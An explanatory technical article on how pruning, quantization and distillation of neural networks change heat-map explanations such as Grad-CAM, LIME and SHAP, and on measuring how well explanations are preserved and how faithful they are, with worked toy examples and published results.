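# Scoring model compression and explanation quality together: what combined metrics measure and how far they can be trusted

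## Model compression, explanations and what makes an explanation good

Model compression means making a trained neural network smaller so that it needs less memory and computation to run. Developers compress networks to fit them onto phones, cameras, vehicles and small computers such as the Raspberry Pi. An explanation is information about why a network gave a particular output. For an image classifier, it is usually a heat map laid over the picture.

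Apps that diagnose plant diseases use both model compression and explanations. *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that uses one small network in place of four large ones. The four together reached 99.15% accuracy on diseased leaves, and the small one, with its numbers cut to 8 bits, reached 97.46% at 1/671 of the size. *AgriKD* (2026) reports a similar small network that takes about two milliseconds per image on a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer board for use in the field. *SugarcaneShuffleNet* (2025) presents a third app, which gives farmers a heat map with each diagnosis to show which parts of the leaf influenced it.

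Suppose a developer wants both the compressed network and the heat map, and accuracy has held up well. The accuracy figure does not show whether farmers can rely on the map, because compression can change explanations while leaving predictions almost unchanged.

### Three ways to shrink a network

Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to matter least. These can be single weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies its inputs. Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Prune-Quantize-Distill*, rank all the weights of an image classifier such as ResNet-18 by absolute value, set the smallest to zero and train the network further so that the remaining weights can compensate. The share of weights that are zero is called the sparsity. A network with scattered zeros takes less storage, but ordinary processors often run it no faster.

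Structured pruning removes whole channels, the parallel units that make up a layer, and leaves a narrower network. It can do far more damage. Das and colleagues removed 3% of the channels in one type of layer of Qwen3.5 0.8B, a small language model, and its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 84 to 45 out of 100. A short round of further training raised it to 59. When they removed 1%, the same training lowered the score, so retraining doesn't always help. Two equally sparse networks can therefore differ greatly, depending on what the developer removed and whether training followed.

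Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. The usual procedure divides each weight by a fixed scale and stores the result rounded to an integer. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 is stored as 2, which the network later converts back to 0.2. According to Das and colleagues, a language model with 7 billion weights needs 28 GB at 32 bits, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists formats that go down to 2 bits.

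Post-training quantization rounds the values in a finished network, using a small set of sample inputs to help choose the scales. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, applied it to five image classifiers at 8 and at 4 bits, choosing the rounded weights so that each layer's output stayed close to the original's. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the network is still learning, which lets the weights adapt to it. Training needs nonzero slopes, but rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so developers substitute a slope of 1.

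Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. An output of 80% rust and 15% blight tells the student more than the bare label "rust" does, because it also shows which diseases look alike to the teacher. To bring out the smaller probabilities, developers divide the raw scores of both networks by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities. Zhou and Shen then minimize

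α · (error on the true labels) + (1 − α) · T² · (divergence of the student's softened outputs from the teacher's),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. In the leaf-disease app the four large networks were the teacher. The student stood at 98.53% after distillation and lost about one more point when its developers quantized it.

The methods can be combined, and their savings multiply. If half the weights are zero and the other half take 8 bits each instead of 32, the compression ratio is about 2 × 4 = 8, ignoring the space needed to record where the zeros are.

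### Where explanations come from

Most explanations of image classifiers are attributions, which give each pixel or region a number for its part in the prediction. The simplest, the gradient map, uses the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel gets a high value if a slight change in its brightness would change the score a lot. These maps tend to look speckled because the derivative can differ sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

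Grad-CAM works on a coarser grid. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture the network detected each of its learned patterns. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map and averages it over the grid, which gives one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and drops the negative values:

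heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ),

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and αₖ its averaged gradient. In ResNet-18, with a photo of the usual input size, the grid has 7 × 7 cells, which the software stretches over the whole picture. Grad-CAM can point to a part of a leaf, then, but hardly to a single spot on it.

LIME and SHAP don't need access to the network's internals. LIME divides the image into patches, hides random selections of them and records the network's output for each altered image. It then fits a linear model to these results, giving more weight to the images closest to the original. Each patch's coefficient in this model is its attribution.

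SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose an image has two patches, A and B. The network gives "rust" a probability of 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only A visible, 0.3 with only B visible and 0.9 with both visible. Patch A adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.6 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives B a value of 0.3, and the two values add up to the total rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of patches, so SHAP software usually samples or approximates.

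LIME and SHAP can query the small network exactly as it runs on the device. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM need gradients, and a network that rounds its intermediate values as well as its weights has no useful ones. A developer then has to compute the map on a simulation of the quantized network, which could also differ from the network on the farmer's device.

Language models can also write explanations of their own answers. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covers two forms of such self-explanation. In the first, the model is prompted to reason step by step before it answers. In the second, a counterfactual, the model is prompted to pick out the important words of the input and then rewrite the input, with as few edits as possible, so that the answer would change. Unlike an attribution, which is a calculation on the network, a self-explanation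 is text the network generates, and nothing in the procedure ties that text to the computation behind the answer. Wang and colleagues note that it may obscure the model's actual reasoning.

### Four properties of an explanation

People can mean at least four things when they call a compressed model's explanation "good". An explanation can be good in any one of these senses without being good in the other three, as some invented cases from the leaf app show.

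| Property | What one compares | A case in which only this property holds |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | The compressed model's explanation with the original model's, for the same input | The software draws the edges in the photo, whichever network it is explaining. The two maps match, but the edges run all over the picture and have nothing to do with either network. |
| Faithfulness | The explanation with what drives the output of the model it explains | After compression the network relies on the colour of the soil instead of the diseased spot. A map spread across the soil is accurate, though it misses the spot, differs from the original's map and covers thousands of pixels. |
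| Localization | The explanation with a region that people have marked as the object | The map evenly fills a large diseased patch. Both networks rely on the soil, and the original's map showed the soil. |
| Low explanation complexity | The number of features that carry weight with the number available | The map marks one pixel in a corner, which the network ignores. The original's map marked the diseased spot. |

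Published results are messier than these cases, but they also show that preservation and faithfulness can differ. Rabbi and colleagues compared the maps of each quantized classifier with those of its 32-bit original. For the EfficientNet-B0 network, preservation at 8 bits was poor, with a correlation of 0.67 for Grad-CAM and only 0.23 for LIME. They also tested faithfulness by tracking the network's confidence as it fell when they blacked out the regions that a map ranked highest, and as it rose when they revealed the same regions on a blurred image. The gap between the two results, which should be large for a faithful map, went from 0.24 to 0.31 for Grad-CAM and from 0.16 to 0.18 for LIME. They interpret this as showing that the new maps describe the quantized network about as well as the old maps described the original.

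LIME's random sampling could explain some of the low correlation, but probably not much, because the LIME maps of another network, DenseNet161, correlated at 0.99 under the same procedure. The title's claim of "same predictions" is less well supported, since Rabbi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal but give no accuracy figures.

The opposite pattern appears in language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines models with some of their attention layers removed, the parts that relate words to one another. The top-ranked features tended to be similar in the pruned and original models, yet faithfulness scores fell. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the scores depend on the model's confidence, which pruning also lowered.

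Localization is the easiest of the four to mistake for faithfulness, because a heat map that sits on the diseased spot looks right. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations, places localization tests under plausibility, meaning agreement with human expectations. The review points out that a map that always highlights the centre of the picture can score well on these tests, and that a faithful map of a network that relies on the background will score badly. A low localization score may therefore be due to either the explanation or the network.

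Dembinsky and colleagues do not include preservation among the seven qualities they want from an explanation. They choose not to require matching explanations from different models, because two models can reach the same prediction for different reasons. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), an earlier review, does require two models to have the same explanations if they give the same outputs for all inputs, at least where the explanation method uses only inputs and outputs. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier review's condition almost never applies to a compressed model. A compressed network that picks the same label as the original on most test images has not matched it on all inputs, and its probabilities will usually differ even where the labels agree. A change in its explanation is therefore not by itself an error.

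Researchers use "compact" to describe both models and explanations, which makes the two meanings easy to confuse. Das and colleagues call a language model compact when it has few parameters, and the compression ratio captures this kind of compactness in terms of bytes. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, "compactness" is the size of the explanation, which depends on how many pixels or words carry weight. Even a 4-bit network can easily produce a map that highlights the entire picture.

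Findings are mixed on whether smaller networks tend to have simpler explanations. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning of ResNet-18 made its maps both sparser and more faithful. *Smaller is Better* (2025), on networks for vehicle cameras, found that pruned networks gave maps with clearer outlines of pedestrians but not necessarily sparser ones. It seems a map can look clearer without highlighting fewer pixels.

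### The order of work

Anyone judging a compressed model has to decide whether its explanations should match the original's (preservation) or reflect how the compressed model itself works (faithfulness). A hospital that has checked the original network's heat maps against its doctors' judgement, and wants that check to remain valid after compression, needs preservation. A farmer who wants to know why his phone reported rust needs faithfulness to the network on the phone. Rabbi and colleagues frame the choice between 8 and 4 bits the same way. Their 8-bit maps stay closer to the original's, while their 4-bit maps still identify regions that matter to the network in use. Dembinsky and colleagues put faithfulness first when in doubt.

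The second step is to measure the explanations for both networks, using the same inputs and the same settings of the explanation method. The measure then needs checking too. Few published measures come with a threshold for a good score, so Dembinsky and colleagues advise using several and comparing each score with that of a random or naive explanation. A faithfulness test can also mislead in ways that no threshold would reveal. For example, if a leaf has two identical spots, hiding one may leave the prediction unchanged even though the network uses both.

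It makes sense to consider explanation quality alongside size only after that. One can compare the two figures side by side or merge them into a single score, as some researchers have proposed. The last step is to decide what to do with the compressed model, and the options go beyond accepting or rejecting it. Rabbi and colleagues, for instance, would keep EfficientNet-B0 at full precision where explanations are essential, stop at 8 bits for ResNet-18 where close agreement with the original's attributions matters, and allow DenseNet161 to go down to 4 bits.

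## Why a compressed model can predict the same and explain differently

Developers tune compression to preserve a network's outputs on ordinary inputs, whether they retrain a pruned network, choose rounded weights or distil a student. But gradient maps and Grad-CAM depend on the slopes of the outputs, while LIME and SHAP depend on the outputs for images with some parts hidden. The usual compression procedures don't hold either of these fixed. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, blame this omission for the distorted heat maps they found after pruning and distillation.

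### Two models that agree on all the data

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal in the data, such as the darkness of two spots on a leaf that darken together. The original model is f = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂. A developer prunes the weight on x₂, and retraining raises the weight on x₁ to 1, so the compressed model is g = x₁. It agrees with f on every input in the data. For example, both output 1 at (1, 1).

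Gradient-times-input is an attribution that multiplies each input's value by the slope of the output with respect to that input. At (1, 1) it gives (0.5, 0.5) for f and (1, 0) for g. Cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two attributions have the same proportions, comes to

(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) / (√0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.71.

Preservation is therefore imperfect, but neither explanation is wrong. Setting x₁ to zero lowers f's output by 0.5 and g's by 1. Setting x₂ to zero lowers f's output by 0.5 and leaves g's unchanged. Each drop equals that input's attribution, so both explanations are faithful. They differ because the models differ.

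There are infinitely many such models. Since x₁ − x₂ is zero throughout the data, adding any multiple of it to f leaves the predictions there unchanged. Adding half of it gives g. Adding ten times the difference to f gives 10.5·x₁ − 9.5·x₂, which still outputs 1 at (1, 1) but has the attribution (10.5, −9.5).

In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) use this construction for data on any flat surface and then prove a version for curved ones. They assume that an image with D pixel values varies in only d independent ways, where d is much smaller than D. They show that for any classifier and any target heat map, there is another classifier with identical outputs on all the data and a gradient map close to the target. If no value in either map exceeds 0.5 in size, the mean squared distance between the maps is at most d/D. With 150,000 pixel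 values and 1,500 independent ways to vary, this limit is 0.01. This is possible because training determines the slopes only in the directions in which the data vary, and most of a gradient map describes other directions.

The theorem shows how much a network's explanations can change while its predictions stay the same, but not how much compression changes them, because ordinary compression doesn't optimize the network towards a target explanation map.

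Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. For f and g, the data lie in the direction in which both inputs rise together, so the trimmed attribution is (0.5, 0.5) for both models. Trimming restores preservation, but the attribution no longer shows that g ignores x₂. The untrimmed version is better for predicting what the compressed model would do if only one spot darkened.

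### What pruning removes

A network often has several paths from input to output that carry the same information. If compression removes some of them, the retrained network can still produce the same outputs through the others, as in the step from f to g.

Pruning can also make an explanation tidier. Suppose the original model is 10.5·x₁ − 9.5·x₂, and one path computes f while the other computes 10·(x₁ − x₂). The second path outputs zero on all the data, so a pruning method that ranks parts by their effect on the output would remove it first. The predictions on the data would stay the same, but the attribution would change from (10.5, −9.5) to (0.5, 0.5).

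In larger networks, too, explanations can change while outputs stay similar. Tan (2024), in *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, removed only the least important neurons and saw no noticeable change in predictive performance, but the explanations changed drastically. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* reports that in language models, the overlap between the top-ranked features of the original and pruned models shrinks as more attention layers are removed. The paper suggests that a layer with a small effect may still carry information that matters for explanations.

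Pruning can also move the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) plots this for small networks with two inputs and 3,000 hidden neurons. Removing 1,000 neurons changed the boundary, and where it moved depended on the rule for choosing which neurons to remove. A shift through a region with few data points reduces accuracy only slightly, but it can affect both gradients and the model's predictions on masked inputs.

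In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned networks for chest X-rays and skin lesions to 95% sparsity and examined the feature maps and gradients that Grad-CAM uses. In the X-ray version of ResNet-50, removing the smallest weights left the feature maps active, and the share of near-zero values in them fell from 58% to 3%. But the share of gradients below 0.0001 rose from 29% to 100%, which left Grad-CAM with almost no gradient signal for weighting the feature maps.

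With another pruning method, SNIP, the share of tiny gradients stayed at 30%. SNIP scores each weight by its size times the slope of the training error with respect to it, so it keeps the weights that most affect the error. But Khalid and colleagues trained the SNIP networks after pruning and did not retrain the others, so the pruning rule, the training or both could explain the difference. Accuracy had also collapsed in the networks pruned of their smallest weights, so they are a poor example of unchanged predictions. Tiny gradients also don't spoil a map by themselves, because if every gradient shrank by the same factor, the map would look the same once rescaled. The gradients' relative sizes must therefore have changed too.

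### What rounding disturbs

Quantization keeps every path but slightly changes its strength. If a model has weights 0.26 and 0.24, rounding them to the nearest tenth gives 0.3 and 0.2. At (1, 1) the output is still 0.5 because the two errors cancel. They don't cancel in the attribution, which lists the weights separately, so the first of two almost equal features now scores 50% higher than the second.

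Deeper networks add another effect because many of their units output zero for any negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. If rounding moves a unit's input from 0.01 to −0.01, its output changes by only 0.01, but its slope drops from 1 to 0, so all the paths through that unit disappear from the gradient map for that image. Rounding also clips values outside the range of the new number format, which can remove a slope in the same way.

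The layers where rounding causes the largest errors are not always the ones where it changes the explanations most. Chung, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, converted three image classifiers to 4 bits one layer at a time, from input to output. After each step they measured the error in the layer's activations and the similarity of the heat maps to the original model's. In ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, the activation error grew most in the late layers, but the smaller errors in early layers changed the heat maps more. Chung and colleagues attribute this to early errors passing through all the later layers.

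The order in which the layers were converted could explain part of the result more simply. The experiment always converted the early layers first, when the maps still matched the original's and had the most room to diverge. Converting each layer on its own, or starting from the output end, would separate the effect of a layer's position from the effect of when it was converted.

### What a student does not learn

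A distilled student usually starts from random weights and often has a different structure from its teacher. Training compares only its final probabilities with the teacher's. If two clues always appear together in the data, the student can use just one and still match a teacher that uses both.

Different training inputs could prevent this. The teacher f outputs 0.5 at (0, 1) and the student g outputs 0, so one such input in the training set would expose the difference. In practice, more varied inputs seem to help only partly. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained students on the teacher's outputs alone, without the true labels. A small digit classifier agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough examples. A larger network, ResNet-56, trained on photos in 100 classes, agreed far less often with a teacher of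 the same architecture, even after the researchers added artificial images. They conclude that a key reason is that training fails to find the solution that matches the teacher. The students did not fully agree with the teacher even on the images used for distillation.

For many student models, "predicts the same" means only that the accuracy is similar. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on up to 20% of them. Where their labels differ, their heat maps may differ simply because the maps are for different labels.

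### What happens when patches are hidden

LIME and SHAP query the networks on inputs for which compression did not have to preserve the output. In the example with two inputs, hiding a feature means setting it to zero:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Occurs in the data? | Output of f | Output of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | No | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |

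A linear fit to these outputs again gives the attributions (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and the difference comes entirely from the two inputs that never occur.

In this toy case the unusual inputs reveal something true about each model, but with photos this is less certain. A leaf covered in grey squares resembles nothing in the training set, and a network's output for it may say little about how the network uses real leaves. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), explanations from such inputs depend partly on the random seed and on tendencies that come from the network's design rather than its training. A changed LIME map may therefore mean that the compressed network relies on different parts of the leaf, or only that it reacts differently to grey squares.

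### Shortcuts or essentials

Unconstrained slopes explain why attributions can move, but not in which direction. Researchers have proposed two opposite answers.

Park and colleagues argue that a small network lacks the capacity for its normal way of deciding and has to use shortcuts that people cannot follow. If so, heat maps should drift off the object, and the drift should get worse as the network shrinks, whichever method made it small. The claim appears in the paper's introduction, and the experiments don't test it directly. One result counts against it, because networks of the same small size kept maps much closer to the original's when a training term rewarded matching heat maps. Lack of capacity therefore can't have been the whole problem. Stanton and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, since their student networks diverged from teachers of equal size.

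The more recent pruning papers *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* and *Smaller is Better* start from the premise that large networks are redundant. On this view, removing the redundancy forces a network to rely on a few essential features, so moderate pruning should concentrate the explanation map on the object and remove the background from it. Quantization should not have this benefit, because it removes no connections.

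Neither view settles what happens to faithfulness, since an accurate map of a network that uses shortcuts would show the shortcuts. *Smaller is Better* argues that pruning improves faithfulness because a pruned network computes a smoother function, so its gradients are smaller and its maps contain less noise. But whether gradients shrink depends on what the pruning removes. Going from f to g raises the length of the gradient from 0.71 to 1, while removing the path that computes 10·(x₁ − x₂) lowers it from about 14.2 to 0.71.

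*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* acknowledges that the redundancy view has a limit. Once the surplus is gone, further pruning may squeeze several features into the same units. The paper checked this on photos of parachutes, using a method that groups a network's internal activity into recurring visual patterns. In the original ResNet-18, the main patterns were bright canopies against the sky. From 30% sparsity, the patterns began to mix canopies with water and unrelated textures. At 70%, most were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had fallen only from 84.2% to 84.0%. This looks similar to the decline that Park and colleagues describe, but the check covered only one class of photos, and the researchers judged the patterns by eye.

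A third possibility is that pruning makes little difference to what a network represents. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) compared this hypothesis with the other two, that pruning helps and that it harms. They counted the units in ResNet-50 that respond to recognizable concepts, such as a texture or an object. A unit qualified if its most active area overlapped enough with the pixels people had labelled with the concept. The count held steady until fewer than about 17% of the weights remained, and then fell along with accuracy.

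The total number of concept detectors can stay steady even when many individual detectors change. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the original concept units were still concept detectors, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept as before. So only a little over half of the original detectors stayed the same (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). The count also doesn't include how strongly each detector influences the prediction, which is what an attribution measures. Frankle and Bau's result is therefore compatible with large changes in heat maps.

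On this evidence, the redundancy view is plausible for moderate pruning and the shortcut view is plausible for severe compression. In the two-input example, the explanation can change even if neither view is correct.

### Movement without compression

Explanations also differ between networks of the same size that were trained with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights, the order of the training examples and other chance elements of training, so different seeds lead to different solutions, much as f and g are different solutions for the same data. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that on average 40–60% of the most important units in an explanation, such as words, changed with the seed.

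*Agree to Disagree* (2021) attributes such differences to the networks rather than the explanation methods, because the differences appeared with both gradient-based and masking methods. They did not appear with support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose training has a single best solution.

The explanation methods LIME, SmoothGrad and sampled SHAP use random sampling, so their results vary slightly between runs even on the same network and image. Taking four times as many samples roughly halves this variation, and using the same masks for the original and compressed networks removes much of it from the comparison. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM have no sampling step.

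Importance scores can vary because of randomness in training or in the explanation method. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared the two, using networks that take records of students' weekly behaviour in four courses. Five networks trained with different seeds gave widely varying scores for the same students, while five runs of the explanation method on the best network varied much less. The explanation method could well be the larger source of variation if it relies on sampling and uses very few samples.

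A good test of training randomness must hold everything else constant. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) started from 200 fine-tuned copies of a French language model, with accuracies from 93.1% to 96.6%, and selected 100 that were statistically equivalent. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) also keeps only the texts that all the selected models label the same way. It explains the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and involves no sampling. With these controls, any difference between two explanations of the same text must come from the trained models.

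The same precautions apply when comparing a compressed model's explanations with the original's. Repeating an explanation on the original model shows how much it varies from sampling alone. If the developer retrained the model after pruning, the fair comparison is with a copy of the original that had the same extra training but kept all its weights. A distilled student starts from random weights, so the fair comparison is with a second full-size network trained from a different seed.

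Post-training quantization rounds a trained model's weights without retraining it, and the rounded weights stay close to the originals. If this changes the explanation maps as much as retraining with a new seed would, the rounding has had an unusually large effect. But that comparison doesn't help a hospital that needs the compressed model to preserve the original's explanations, because its doctors checked one particular network.

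## Comparing explanations before and after compression

A preservation score measures how similar the original and compressed models' explanations of the same input are. Computing it takes a few lines of code, but the choices made beforehand need more care because some can change the result as much as compression does.

### Setting up the comparison

Both networks need the same inputs, cropped and scaled in the same way, and the explanation method needs the same settings. For LIME, these include how the image is divided into patches and which random masks are used. For Grad-CAM, they include the layer, which may have no exact counterpart in a distilled student.

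Both explanations also have to be for the same class. Attribution software often explains whichever class the network ranks first. If the original model predicts "pizza" and the compressed model predicts "steak", the comparison is between evidence for pizza and evidence for steak. In a network with only two classes, the two explanations are nearly opposites, since whatever raises one class's score tends to lower the other's. Grad-CAM drops negative values, so the two maps can highlight different places even if both networks use the same pixels in the same way. Explaining the original model's predicted class in both networks avoids this problem.

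Images on which the two models predict different labels still belong in a separate group. Suppose the maps correlate at 0.90 on the 95% of images where the labels agree and at −0.40 on the other 5%. The pooled average is 0.835, which looks like mild drift across all images and doesn't accurately describe either group.

### Four measures of similarity

Write the original model's map as a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ and the compressed model's map as y₁, …, yₙ, with means x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation is

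r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

It runs from −1 to 1 and stays the same if one map is uniformly brighter or has stronger contrast. Cosine similarity has the same formula without the subtraction of the means:

cos = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² · Σyᵢ²).

For maps without negative values, such as Grad-CAM's, it can't fall below 0.

Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. With σₓ² and σᵧ² for the variances of the two maps and σₓᵧ for their covariance, it is

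SSIM = (2x̄ȳ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((x̄² + ȳ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The factors with the means compare overall brightness, and the others compare contrast and pattern. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows across the picture and averages the results.

Top-k intersection over union (IoU) compares only the k highest-ranked pixels in each map. It divides the number of pixels in both top-k sets by the number in at least one.

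These measures can disagree even on a map with five patches. Suppose the original model's map is (6, 5, 4, 3, 2), k = 2, and SSIM is computed over the whole map without the constants.

| Compressed model's map | Pearson | Cosine | SSIM | Top-2 IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1): half as bright | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| (6, 4, 5, 3, 2): second and third patches swapped | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
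| (6, 5, 2, 3, 4): top two unchanged, the rest reversed | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| (2, 3, 4, 5, 6): completely reversed | −1.00 | 0.78 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

Cosine similarity is still 0.78 when the ranking is fully reversed, because every patch has a positive value and the shared positive level dominates the sum. This makes it a poor choice on its own for heat maps with a bright background. SSIM falls when a map only gets dimmer, though dimming hardly matters if the software rescales each map before displaying it. IoU suits a user who looks only at the brightest region, but it can change sharply when two patches with similar values swap ranks.

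IoU is also inconvenient to interpret because even unrelated maps score above zero. If the top 20% of pixels in each of two maps were chosen at random, the selections would share about 4% of the image and together cover about 36%, giving an IoU of about 0.11.

### Two training runs as a yardstick

One way to judge a similarity score is to compare it with the score for maps from two uncompressed training runs. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 200 networks with different random seeds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then compared gradient maps of the same picture from different networks. The average Pearson correlation was 0.61, the same as for maps of two different pictures from a single network. By SSIM, maps of the same picture from different networks were less alike (0.25) than maps of different pictures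 from the same network (0.50).

On that dataset, a correlation of 0.61 between the original model's map and the compressed model's map would not even show that the maps depend on the picture. On photos of colon tissue, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.00, so a score of 0.61 would mean a clear loss.

The baseline similarity between maps from separately trained networks also depends on the explanation method. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained the same architecture twice to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The average SSIM between the two networks' maps ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, which used photos of the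 retina, reports median correlations mostly between 0 and 0.25 for two architectures, each trained on different portions of the data. A developer therefore has to measure the baseline with the same architecture, data and explanation method as the compressed model.

*Agree to Disagree* instead trains a simple classifier to tell which of two networks produced a map. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the explanations count as fully consistent. With an accuracy of a, consistency is 1 − 2·|a − 0.5|. For SHAP maps of handwritten digits, the classifier told networks with different seeds apart with about 97% accuracy, so consistency was around 5%. The average across all the deep networks tested was about 33%. This measure detects differences well but doesn't show how large they are, because a faint mark in the same corner of every map from one network would be enough to identify it.

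### What quantization changes

Rabbi and colleagues provide the fullest measurements for quantization. They fine-tuned each pretrained network on two small two-class datasets before quantizing it. One dataset has 1,250 photos of pizza and steak, and the other has 1,000 photos labelled "bike" or "bicycle" from a collection of vehicles in Bangladesh. The table gives the average correlation between each quantized network's maps and those of its 32-bit original, with the two datasets pooled. The last column gives IoU for the top 20% of pixels.

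| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits | LIME IoU, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.799 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.692 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.168 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.143 |

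The choice of network matters more here than the number of bits. DenseNet161's LIME maps barely change at 4 bits, while EfficientNet-B0's maps lose most of their resemblance to the originals at 8 bits. An IoU of 0.143 means that about a quarter of the pixels in the top fifth of one map are also in the top fifth of the other, compared with a fifth by chance.

Rabbi and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture, for instance to the many connections between layers in DenseNet161. This explanation is plausible, and they cite an earlier study in which EfficientNet-B0 was also highly sensitive to quantization. But the five networks differ in many ways at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature. They also report no comparison between two uncompressed runs, so it is unclear how far the figures for ResNet18, for example, are from what a new seed would produce.

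Compression changed EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps far more than its Grad-CAM maps, which shows why one explanation method is not enough. Rabbi and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from inconsistencies in the network's internal representations. Resolution may also contribute, because Grad-CAM's coarse map can stay similar while the finer patches that LIME highlights shift within each grid cell.

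For every network and both methods, the 8-bit maps were closer to the original network's maps than the 4-bit maps were. The gap was widest for LIME on ResNet18, where the average difference in correlation was about three times its standard deviation across images. It was tiny for DenseNet161, whose 8-bit and 4-bit Grad-CAM maps correlated at 0.995 with each other but only at about 0.976 with the original's. Rounding error alone should leave the 8-bit maps closer to the original's than to the much coarser 4-bit ones, so most of DenseNet161's small change may come from some step that both conversions share.

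Rabbi and colleagues separately examined the images that the original network classified correctly and the quantized network got wrong. The two networks' Grad-CAM maps for these images had little in common. At 8 bits, average correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.05 on the food photos and from −0.36 to −0.11 on the vehicles, and IoU was generally below 0.12, about what chance would give. They conclude that a flipped prediction usually comes with a shift to different image regions. But one would also expect negative correlations if each map explained the label its own network had chosen. In that case, part of the shift comes from comparing evidence for different labels, such as pizza and steak.

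Faithfulness changed less. They tested it by hiding a map's top-ranked regions (deletion) or revealing them (insertion). For Grad-CAM, the gap between the deletion and insertion scores stayed almost the same on most networks. On DenseNet161, for example, it went from 0.368 to 0.364 at 4 bits. The gap was less stable for LIME, and on VGG19 it fell by about a fifth at 4 bits, from 0.425 to 0.336.

Rabbi and colleagues infer from this stability that quantization did not noticeably change the features behind the predictions. That inference is too strong if they tested each network with its own maps, as the comparison by precision suggests. Two networks can rely on different regions and still score equally well if each map marks the regions its own network uses.

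Chung and colleagues ran their layer-by-layer experiment on a more demanding task, 500 photos from ImageNet. They measured preservation, which they call "fidelity", using the Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and SSIM between the original network's map and the quantized network's. They tested Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Similarity generally fell as they quantized more layers, and it fell least for layer-wise relevance propagation.

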